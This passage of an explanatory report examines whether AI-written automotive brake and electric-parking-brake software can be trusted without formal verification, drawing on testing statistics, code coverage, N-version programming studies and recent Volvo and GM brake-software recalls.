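# Whether AI-written software for brakes and parking brakes can be trusted without formal verification

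## Brake control software and the ways of checking it

Brake control software reads a vehicle's sensors and commands the motors, pumps and valves that slow the vehicle or hold it still. It runs on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers inside the vehicle. For decades engineers have written this code by hand, or have drawn a model of the controller and used a tool to convert it into code. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now produce it from a written description. Such code counts as AI-written even if a person reviews it afterwards. Whether a person, a tool or a language model wrote the code, a wrong command can keep the car from stopping, make it brake by itself in fast traffic, or let it roll away after the driver has parked it.

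### The control cycle

Control software runs one short routine repeatedly for as long as the machine is on. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, describe how this works in the trucks of the Swedish maker Scania, each of which has tens of electronic control units (ECUs). In every ECU a scheduler, a small program with a fixed timetable, calls each software module once every 10 milliseconds. The module reads its inputs from a shared table of current values, does its calculations and writes the results back. The modules contain no recursion and no unbounded loops, so there is a limit to how long each call can take.

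A module keeps some values in memory between calls. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) describes work with three Scania modules of 150 to 400 lines. One of them warns of a low oil level only after the level has stayed low for a set time, so it has to keep a count between calls. This stored state makes control code harder to check than its length suggests, because the response to an input depends on what happened earlier. A scheduler that calls a module every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 calls in an hour of driving. A fault may appear only after a particular sequence of events, such as a dip in battery voltage just after the driver has asked for the parking brake.

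### The electric parking brake

An electric parking brake replaces the hand lever and cable with a switch and a motor. The motor usually sits on the rear brake caliper, which clamps the brake disc. When the driver operates the switch, the ECU feeds current to the motor through an H-bridge. *Anti-lock Brake System for Integrated Electric Parking Brake Actuator* (2018) describes this as a circuit of four transistors that drives the motor to apply or release the brake and sets the voltage by rapid on-off switching. The motor turns a screw through a belt and reduction gears. A nut travels along the screw and pushes the brake pads towards the disc, and clamping force builds once they touch it. Continental Engineering Services' *Caliper Integrated Electric Parking Brake (EPB-Ci)* gives a clamping time of under one second and a force of up to 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes.

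The ECU has to know when to stop the motor. A force sensor in the caliper would settle the matter, but *Modeling and Clamping Force Tracking Control of an Integrated Electric Parking Brake* (2024) rules one out as too expensive for production cars and of doubtful accuracy when hot. The usual substitute is the motor current. A direct-current motor's torque is proportional to its current, and a tighter clamp takes more torque to tighten further. At steady speed, and leaving friction in the screw aside, the clamping force is roughly

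F ≈ 2π · n · η · k · i / p

where i is the current, k the motor's torque constant, n the gear ratio, η the efficiency of the gears and p the distance the nut moves per turn of the screw.

Motor current is an imperfect measure of clamping force. A motor at rest generates no opposing voltage, so current surges when it starts, while the pads are still clear of the disc. Software that treated this first peak as a sign of a tight clamp would stop the motor too early and leave the car free to roll. Friction and efficiency also change with age and temperature. To get around these problems, Lee, Lee and colleagues combined the current with the motor's angular acceleration in *Braking Force Estimation for Electric Parking Brake (EPB) System Using Current Sensor*, and Ramdane, Ayache and colleagues (2015) used current and voltage in *Low Cost Implemenation Of Sensorless Force Estimation Algorithm*.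 Force can also be inferred from how far the motor has turned, but Lee, Jang and colleagues traced errors in this method to the varying gap between pads and disc in *Novel clamping force control for electric parking brake systems*.

To release the brake, the ECU runs the motor backwards until the gap opens. In a parked car, releasing the brake is more dangerous than applying it, so the code should release it only when several conditions are all met. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), which sets the UN's rules for approving passenger-car brakes, requires that the brake can still be applied but not released after the driver switches off the ignition, with an exception for certain remote-control parking systems. Many cars also release the brake automatically when the driver presses the accelerator to drive off. An error in any of these conditions can let a parked car roll away.

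### The service brake in an electric or hybrid car

The driver works the service brake with the pedal. In a conventional car, the pedal pushes a piston that pressurizes the brake fluid, and the fluid presses the pads against the discs. Alongside this mechanism, software can hold, lower or raise the pressure at individual wheels to keep them from locking or to correct a skid, and it can apply the brakes when the driver does not.

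Electric and hybrid cars can also brake with the drive motor, which runs as a generator, slows the car and returns energy to the battery. In blended braking, software divides the braking between the motor and the hydraulic brakes. In each cycle, it reads the pedal, calculates the deceleration the driver wants, determines how much the motor can supply, and assigns the rest to the hydraulic brakes. If the driver wants 3 metres per second squared and the motor can supply 2, the hydraulic brakes must supply 1. As the battery approaches full charge, the motor's share falls, and the hydraulic share must rise by the same amount at the same time.

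UNECE allows motor braking to act alone at first, provided that the software automatically compensates for changes in motor torque and total braking stays tied to the driver's demand. If the motor suddenly stops braking, the friction brakes must reach at least 75 percent of the compensation within one second. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres in that time. If the software miscalculates the split, the car can brake too hard because both sources supply the same share, or too little because neither does.

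### Hazards, ASILs and safe states

A hazard is a behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as loss of braking. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with higher levels requiring a stricter development process. To set the level, engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (C0 to C3). If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

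*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applied this method for the US road safety agency NHTSA. In one case, a driver brakes hard at medium speed in heavy traffic and the brakes do not respond. Injuries may be fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4) and the driver can do little (C3), which makes ten points and ASIL D. Braking too weakly and braking without a request were also rated ASIL D. These ratings depend on judgement, and the analysts could not agree whether unintended acceleration on a busy fast road was C2 or C3. The assessment does not cover blended braking or faults in the parking brake itself.

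A safe state is a way of operating that carries no unreasonable risk. It can be normal operation, reduced operation or "off". For some functions "off" is enough. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) sets the same safe state for all its safety goals, which is that the cruise control disengages. The driver still has both pedals. "Off" is nearly enough for conventional hydraulic brakes too, because after a serious electronic fault the ECU can shut down its own functions and the driver can still brake with the pedal. But Becker and colleagues point out that a car without stability control is more likely to skid. They accept that risk because a faulty stability control could itself cause a skid.

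Without a hydraulic path from the pedal, cutting the power is no longer a safe fallback. In a dissertation on brakes powered only by electric motors, Schrade concludes that such a system must guarantee at least a low deceleration at ASIL D. Cutting the power would remove that deceleration. The issue is no longer remote, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2024) records the adoption of amendments for brakes that use stored electrical energy for both their control signals and their force.

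The right response to a fault in a parking brake depends on whether the brake has clamped. Once it has, the ECU can cut the power safely, because UNECE requires a purely mechanical device to hold the parts in place. If the ECU cuts the power half a second earlier, the pads may barely touch the disc, and the car may roll when the driver gets out. Clamping at every fault is also unsafe, because a moving car can spin if the rear brakes clamp without control of wheel slip, according to *Modeling and Clamping Force Tracking Control of an Integrated Electric Parking Brake*. Becker and colleagues put the typical interval for detecting a fault and reaching a safe state at only 150 to 250 milliseconds, which is 15 to 25 calls of a module on Scania's timetable.

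### Five ways of checking code

In a code review, someone other than the author reads the program and looks for mistakes. Reviewers can notice problems that no tool is set up to catch, such as a missing release condition or a requirement that makes no sense. How much they find depends on their knowledge and patience. Amilon and colleagues think that review by experienced engineers may be enough for code written by experienced engineers, but not for code from less trusted sources.

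Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Engineers measure how thorough a set of tests is by its coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Full coverage still leaves most situations untried. A module with 20 on-off values among its inputs and stored state has about a million combinations of those values, not counting the different orders in which they can occur.

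Simulation connects the controller to a computer model of the vehicle. The model calculates how the motor, brakes and tyres respond to each command and feeds the resulting sensor values back to the controller, so engineers can test an emergency stop on ice without risk to anyone. In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the ECU is real and only the vehicle is simulated. The results depend on the model. *Modeling and Clamping Force Tracking Control of an Integrated Electric Parking Brake* needed four separate lines, fitted to measurements, to represent friction in the screw alone.

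Static analysis inspects source code automatically without running it. In the car industry, much of this analysis checks for violations of MISRA C, a set of guidelines that restricts the C programming language to its less error-prone parts. Mandatory guidelines allow no exceptions, required ones allow exceptions that programmers justify, and advisory ones are recommendations. Tools such as Cppcheck can check a subset of these guidelines. A program can follow every guideline and still release the brake at the wrong moment, because MISRA C covers how people write C and doesn't specify what a parking brake should do.

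Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input and state that the specification allows. A common tool for C programs is Frama-C, which works with specifications written in a logical language called ACSL. Patil and colleagues show how an everyday requirement is turned into such a specification. "The brake lights shall come on at a request" first becomes a detailed rule about operating states and supply voltage, and then a formula. A function contract collects these formulas, which state what must hold before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. Frama-C breaks the contract down into proof obligations, which are single logical statements that automatic solvers try to prove. If the solvers prove all of them, the function meets its contract for every input the contract allows. The proof covers only what is in the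 contract, so if the engineers wrote down the wrong requirement, it shows only that the code meets that wrong requirement.

### AI-written code and rule-generated code

Carmakers have used automatic code generators since long before language models. An engineer draws the controller as a diagram of blocks and states, and the generator translates each element by a fixed rule, so the same diagram and settings always produce the same code. A mistake in a rule recurs wherever the rule applies, so the tool's maker can look for it systematically and correct it once. The diagram also serves as an exact description of what the code should do.

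A language model has no such rules. It builds a program piece by piece from likely continuations of the text so far, usually with an element of chance. Patil and colleagues set this randomness fairly high, at a "temperature" of 0.8, to get more varied programs from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. A lower setting makes the output more repeatable, but it still does not tie each sentence in the description to a fixed line of code. One correct brake program is therefore weak evidence about the next one from the same model. Ordinary language also leaves gaps. An instruction to release the brake when the driver wants to move off does not mention the ignition, so the model determines how the program handles it. Amilon and colleagues, whose group at Scania has checked AI-written vehicle code by proof, class such code as untrusted, along with code from subcontractors and junior developers.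 They mean that it needs explicit specifications and checks, not that it is bad.

### Trusted for what, by whom, on what evidence

Trusting a brake program means trusting it to meet specific requirements. For a parking brake, these would include clamping fully when the driver asks, never releasing with the ignition off, never clamping by itself at speed, and reaching a safe state in time when a part fails. The surrounding design also matters, since code that is acceptable with a hydraulic backup may not be acceptable without one.

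The people who have to trust brake software know very different amounts about it. The manufacturer's engineers can read the code and repeat every test. An approval authority sees much less, although UNECE requires the manufacturer to explain the outline of the software and identify the design methods and tools. The authority may also simulate failures to check how the system responds. Drivers see neither the code nor the tests, and depend on both the manufacturer and the authority.

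Even full compliance with ISO 26262 leaves some risk, so trust in brake software cannot require certainty. The question is whether review, testing, simulation and static analysis are enough to show that an AI-written program meets the requirements of ASIL D, or whether a formal proof is also needed.

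## What testing can establish about rare failures

A single test can show that a brake program fails, but showing that it almost never fails takes a great many tests, and the number rises as the permitted failure rate falls. For random hardware faults, such as a transistor breaking down, the ISO 26262 target at ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The standard sets no failure rate for software, but the hardware target is still a fair benchmark because losing the brakes is just as dangerous when software is the cause.

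Software can have a failure rate, though some engineers think it cannot because it does not wear out and the same inputs and stored values always give the same result. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, accepted that premise in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), but argued that a program's surroundings supply its inputs, and nobody can predict when they will supply the combination that triggers a fault. Failures therefore occur at random times, even though the fault was there from the start.

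### Failure-free hours

Suppose each call of a module has the same small chance p of failing, and the scheduler makes K calls an hour. The chance of T hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^(KT), or very nearly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. With Scania's schedule of 360,000 calls an hour, a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows one failure in 36 trillion calls.

Now suppose that a team runs the software for T hours and sees no failure. If the true rate were λ or worse, a clean run of that length would have a chance of at most e^(−λT). The team can claim a rate below λ with confidence C once this chance has fallen to 1 − C:

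e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 4.6 × 10⁸ failure-free hours (−ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6, divided by the rate), or some 52,500 years for one vehicle running day and night. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 3 × 10⁸ hours for 95 percent confidence. A single failure during testing raises the 99 percent requirement to about 6.6 × 10⁸ hours.

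Testing more vehicles at once shortens the time needed. Ten thousand test cars running around the clock would need a little over five years. A million customers driving an hour a day would need 460 days, but they would be using the software before its testing was complete. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also object to adding up hours across vehicles, because a million copies that each run for an hour give no evidence about what happens in the second hour.

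Finding and fixing faults through testing is also too slow to reach very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which removing successive bugs had cut a program's failures from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. They estimated that reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

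Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion of a program, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore 50%.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens the argument that testing small modules would take too long. A processor that executes a call in 10 microseconds runs a thousand times faster than a 10-millisecond timetable, and a thousand such processors would get through 4.6 × 10⁸ hours of calls in 19 days. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledged that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The remaining doubt is about the test harness, which feeds in the inputs, and the oracle, which determines whether each output is right. Nobody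 can inspect 166 trillion outputs, so the oracle has to be a program too, and it can only be as good as its specification. The inputs come from a vehicle model with its own simplifications.

### Counting uses instead of hours

A parking brake moves only a few times a day, which makes testing easier. Engineers can treat each actuation, meaning one application or release, as one trial and use the same formula to find the number of trials. To show with 99 percent confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a million per actuation, they need about 4.6 million actuations without a failure. At ten seconds each, that takes 533 days on one test rig, or 53 days on ten.

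Butler and Finelli found the same advantage for any system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If each input takes 0.1 seconds to test, testing to their target would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They did not think this helped with real-time control, where inputs arrive continuously.

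A target of one failure per million actuations would still allow four failures a day across a fleet of a million cars that each actuate the parking brake four times a day. Testing for a target a hundred times stricter would take one rig 146 years. Counting actuations also covers only the failures that happen when someone uses the brake. A parking brake can also clamp by itself on a motorway, so tests for that failure have to count hours instead.

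### What the count takes for granted

The formula holds only if the tests match real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. They point out that some critical programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Normal users never enter this mode, so it doesn't appear in the service record. If a new installation occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there regularly despite its spotless record. They also describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

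Stored state causes a related problem. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next call, when the counter returns to zero. If the program were called every 10 milliseconds, it would fail after about 11 minutes. A test suite that restarts the module before each short test would never reach the failure, however many tests it contained. Ladkin and Littlewood's partial answer is to count the whole sequence from one restart to the next as a single trial, provided the software always restarts from the same known state. This might work for a parking brake that keeps nothing in memory between uses, but not for a service brake program that runs for hours.

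Even then, one clean trial may make the next more likely to be clean, so the trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make the results "extremely optimistic".

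The code must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the engineers can justify keeping the old data. This matters more for AI-written code, because a language model's output varies from run to run, and a request to correct one condition may change other parts of the module. If the new code is identical to the old, all the earlier test evidence still applies. If only a few lines differ, engineers can compare the versions and assess what the change could affect. If the model has rewritten the whole module, it is a new program and testing has to start again.

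Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculated how little an old program's record proves about its replacement. Suppose the old program is known to fail with probability q per use, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new program, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − q)c. With q at one in a million and c at 99 percent, this is about one in a hundred. Almost all of that comes from the one percent of doubt about the new program, so stronger evidence about the old one would barely reduce it.

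### What coverage measures

In practice, engineers and the safety standards they follow judge the thoroughness of tests mainly by coverage. Take a line of C that decides whether to release a parking brake:

`if (ignition && (button || accelerator)) release = 1;`

The brake should release if the ignition is on and the driver either presses the release button or presses the accelerator to drive off. Four tests are enough to illustrate the common measures.

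| Test | Ignition on | Button pressed | Accelerator pressed | Brake should release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once. Test 1 alone achieves 100 percent. Branch coverage requires each decision to have come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 to 4 provide it, because the outcome changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in the ignition, between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the button, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the accelerator. MC/DC typically needs one more test than there are conditions. For 20 conditions that is 21 tests, while testing every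 combination would take about a million.

Tests that meet the stricter measure do find more errors. If the programmer had read the accelerator signal the wrong way round, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but in test 3 the software would release the brake when nobody had asked it to.

Now suppose the programmer leaves out the inner brackets. C evaluates "and" before "or", so the brake releases whenever someone presses the accelerator, even with the ignition off. All four tests still pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line. The error appears only when the ignition is off and the accelerator is pressed, a combination that MC/DC does not require. A child playing in a parked car could produce it. With only three conditions, engineers could still catch the error by testing all eight combinations.

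Tests can cover every line of code and still miss a requirement that nobody implemented, such as a check that keeps the brake on while a door is open. Coverage also doesn't show when a line ran or what happened before it. The line that stops the clamping motor counts as covered even if it runs half a second early, during the initial surge of current. A fault that depends on a long sequence of events can be in lines that the tests have executed thousands of times, as with Volvo's 2025 brake recall, where the failure followed a long coast downhill.

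### Code that no requirement asked for

Coverage is more useful for finding code that should not be there. When tests written from the requirements never run some lines, engineers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test, or an earlier condition may make the lines impossible to reach. For example, a module might check for a negative motor current after calling a function that never returns one. The code that handles the negative value would run only if someone changed that function or a memory fault produced such a value, possibly for the first time in a customer's car.

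The lines may also belong to a function that nobody requested. Daniels and Tudor mention the flight simulator hidden in the spreadsheet program Excel 97. In a parking brake, the unrequested function would more plausibly be a workshop mode that winds the motor back so that a mechanic can change the pads. A language model might add one because similar programs often have one. The car would then contain a command that releases the brake without checking any of the usual conditions, and tests based on the requirements would never use it.

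An engineer who is short of time can raise coverage to 100 percent by adding a test that enters the workshop mode. This hides the problem, because the test shows only that the mode works as coded. The engineers need to trace each function to a requirement, and if a function has none, either delete it or specify when the car may use it. They can do this without special tools for a module of 150 to 400 lines, but they have to repeat it each time a model rewrites the module.

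### Programs that fail together

If engineers cannot test one program enough, they could run three versions and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is only about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they are not, it could be as high as one in a hundred per hour. Tests cannot establish whether the failures are independent, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

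Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested in 1986 the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using failure rates high enough to measure. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program from one specification without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more, with its results compared with those of a trusted version. The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

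The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The original paper covered only one application, in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that voting is useless.

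Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, using three programming languages and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs, in different languages and from different companies' tools, drew the wrong circle around three points. Using a second model from another vendor therefore does not guarantee that its program will avoid the first one's errors.

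Voting still reduced failures. Over all possible groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Passing a short acceptance test proves little, because a program that fails on about one percent of inputs, as the worst one did, has roughly one chance in eight of passing 200 random tests. Even for the 27 programs that ran a million tests without failing, the results support only a claim of fewer than about five failures per million inputs, at 99 percent confidence.

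Shared mistakes also undermine the common shortcut of running two programs on the same inputs and accepting the output wherever they agree. If both programs contain the same mistake, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. Similarly, when one model writes both a program and its tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes and fail to catch them.

### Evidence from outside the tests

The strongest objection to these calculations is that engineers don't start from ignorance. They know who wrote the code, how simple it is and how earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics combines a starting belief based on this knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept the method but show that the result depends mostly on the starting belief. After only a thousand hours of testing, an assessor can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more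 or less believed it before testing began.

A good record with earlier products justifies only modest confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and reaching 99 percent requires 98 successes. The earlier products must also be comparable to the new one. Carmakers may find this hard to show for AI-written code, because a new AI model can replace the one that wrote the earlier software before the cars running that software have been on the road for long.

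Suppliers sometimes argue instead that a program is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system, apparently far more than its safety level required. They argue that the client could not rely on this figure without showing that the new installation will receive the same inputs in the same proportions, and that the logs recorded every failure. They doubt anyone could show the first for an operating system. Showing this would be easier for a small brake module that moves unchanged into a nearly identical car, but a newly generated module has no service record to cite.

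In conservative Bayesian inference, a later approach, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure probability is below some limit. The calculation then uses the complete set of beliefs that fits these statements and gives the most pessimistic prediction. This protects against wishful thinking but doesn't save much testing. For a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a requirement of between 46,861 and 51,882 uses without a failure, depending on the starting assumptions.

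A more promising idea is to estimate the probability that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, call this p_nf and write the chance of surviving n independent uses as

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the chance of failure per use if the program does have a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays where it is. A million cars with four actuations a day make a billion actuations in 250 days. If p_nf is 90 percent, the chance that none of them fails because of software is at least 90 percent, and it stays at least that high for the life of the fleet. No feasible number of road tests could support such a claim. The other 10 percent is still a serious risk, since a faulty program with f at one in a million would fail about a thousand times in those 250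 days.

Rushby and colleagues suggest building confidence in stages. For a new aircraft, flight tests and careful development only have to justify flying a small fleet for the first six months. Six months without a failure then help justify the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues have since formalized this approach for self-driving vehicles. A carmaker could do the same by releasing a new brake module to a few thousand cars first. It would have to keep the same module in the meantime, or show that any replacement is an improvement.

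Justifying a value for p_nf is difficult. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating record of similar earlier systems as evidence, which again raises the question of what counts as similar. A formal proof is more direct evidence because it addresses the absence of faults rather than their frequency. But a proof can contain errors or rest on a wrong specification, so it does not make p_nf equal to one. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

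## Brake and parking failures in vehicles on the road

Recall filings are the main public evidence of faults in brake software that passed its maker's checks. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the road safety agency NHTSA, state how many vehicles are involved, describe the fault and explain how the company found it. Companies write these reports themselves and keep them short, but the reports show what kinds of fault pass the checks and how long engineers take to find them.

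### Volvo's brake update

In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 cars in the US because pressing the brake pedal could have no effect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), the company blames a faulty change to the brake control module's software. About 94 percent of the cars were plug-in hybrids, mostly XC90s and XC60s, and the rest were battery-electric.

The fault appeared only in a driving mode that uses the drive motor to slow the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, called "B" mode in Volvo's hybrids and One Pedal Drive in its electric cars. If a car coasted downhill in this mode for at least 90 seconds without the driver touching the brake pedal, the hydraulic brakes could stop building up pressure, however hard the driver then pressed. The driver got no warning, so might discover the failure only on reaching a bend or a queue of traffic. NHTSA gave the time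 as 100 seconds in a later warning to owners. *Volvo Recalls 14,000 EVs And PHEVs Because Their Brakes Might Fail* (Dnistran, 2025) gave the same figure and added that the driver must also have stayed off the accelerator.

Volvo received the first report of the symptom on 13 May. Its engineers reproduced the fault on 11 June, and the company immediately classed it as critical. It alerted owners the next day and launched the recall, with corrected software, on 16 June. By the time of the filing, it knew of three accidents, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA mentions one serious incident caught on camera. Many owners could get the corrected software over the air, but about 1,000 cars still lacked it on 15 July.

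NHTSA traces the fault to the software update for an earlier recall over rear-view cameras that failed when the car was reversing. Dnistran identifies the faulty version as 3.5.14, released in April 2025. According to a release note that Dnistran quotes, the foot brake would "feel less stiff right after starting the car", so the change to the brakes seems to have been deliberate. NHTSA describes the update as over-the-air, but Dnistran reports that only dealers could install it.

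Some of the affected cars had left the factory in May 2019. Their brakes had worked for six years, but that was no evidence about how the new version of the software would behave. This is why Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of test hours after a change.

### How a 90-second fault escapes testing

Volvo did not explain the programming error in its filing. The long delay suggests a timer, or a stored value that drifted until it crossed a limit. If the module ran every 10 milliseconds, as Scania's modules do, it would have run 9,000 times in a row in 90 seconds with the car in the same condition.

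The faulty software would pass a typical short test, which might start the module, select "B" mode, simulate a slope for five seconds, press the pedal and check the pressure. It would also pass a thousand equally short tests with different speeds, slopes and pedal forces, even if those tests together achieved full coverage.

Ordinary driving would rarely expose the fault either. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, and most drivers touch a pedal sooner than that. If a simulated driver touches a pedal at random moments, on average every ten seconds, the chance that any one gap between touches lasts at least 90 seconds is e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,100. The simulation would need about 22 hours of continuous downhill driving, on average, to reach the fault once.

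That is a tiny amount of testing compared with the hundreds of millions of hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. An engineer could have checked a long coast in two minutes on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, but the difficulty was thinking to try one. The requirement that pressing the pedal must always build up pressure is easy to write down without specifying hills or driving modes, but anyone who tests it has to choose particular hills, modes and durations.

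### General Motors' anti-lock fault

General Motors corrected a brake fault in 2024, then had to recall many more cars in 2026 because the correction had not fully worked. The first recall covered 21,469 all-wheel-drive Cadillac Lyriqs in the US. Including cars in Canada and Mexico, the total was 24,200, according to CBT News' *GM recalls 24,200 Cadillac Lyriq EVs in North America*.

Anti-lock braking software compares the speed of each wheel with the speed of the car. If a wheel slows much faster than the car, the software treats it as about to lock, releases some brake pressure so that the wheel can turn again, and then restores the pressure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-589* (2024), GM reports that below 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour), the software could falsely detect wheel slip on a dry road. If a particular sequence of wheel movements followed, the software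 kept releasing pressure, and the brakes became weak or stopped working.

In October 2023, GM received a complaint that may have concerned this fault, and in February and March 2024 it received reports of two minor accidents. It opened an investigation at the end of May and decided on 1 August to recall the cars. Its investigators found no other cases in the field data. The new software corrected the false detection of wheel slip. By July 2026, 21,304 of the 21,469 cars had received it from dealers or over the air, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2026).

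On 29 October 2026 GM filed a second recall, this time for 67,380 electric vehicles. Lenta.ru's *General Motors объявил отзыв машин из-за проблем с тормозами* (2026) lists 44,585 Lyriqs, 18,802 Cadillac Vistiqs, 3,911 Chevrolet Blazer EVs and 82 Cadillac Celestiqs. According to Daily Voice's *Dangerous Defects Force Huge Recall Of GM Vehicles* (2026), a software error could make the brakes stop working if the driver braked lightly in a sharp, slow turn while crossing a bump or dip, such as the end of a driveway. The brakes came back when the driver pressed the pedal again, but a car moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about four metres in a second. GM began investigating after a Lyriq ran into a garage.

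GM identified 24 complaints that might relate to the fault, including 20 reports of minor crashes and two of minor injuries. TechRadar's *GM issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs* adds that all the crashes happened at low speed. The complaints date from February 2024 to June 2026. Some came before the first correction, so the total does not show how many crashes that correction failed to prevent.

Daily Voice reports that GM found an earlier recall, presumably the one in 2024, had not fully solved the problem. GM's description of the 2024 fix mentions the false detection of wheel slip, but not the later step in which the software kept releasing brake pressure. If that second error remained, anything else that set off the anti-lock system by mistake, such as a bump in a tight turn, could bring the failure back. This explanation is only an inference from two short descriptions.

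The correction was still incomplete in early November, three years after the first complaint. Hooke (2026), in *General Motors recalls Cadillac, Blazer, GMC, Chevy vehicles over software, mechanical issues*, reported that GM had new software for every affected model except the 2023 and 2024 Lyriqs, the models in the first recall. Dealers had to stop delivering those cars until the software was ready.

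This fault would also be hard to find by simulation. The vehicle model would have to reproduce how individual wheels speed up and slow down when a turning car crosses a dip. A simpler model that kept all four wheels pressed evenly onto a flat road would never produce the sequence, however long it ran.

### Wrong settings and wrong versions

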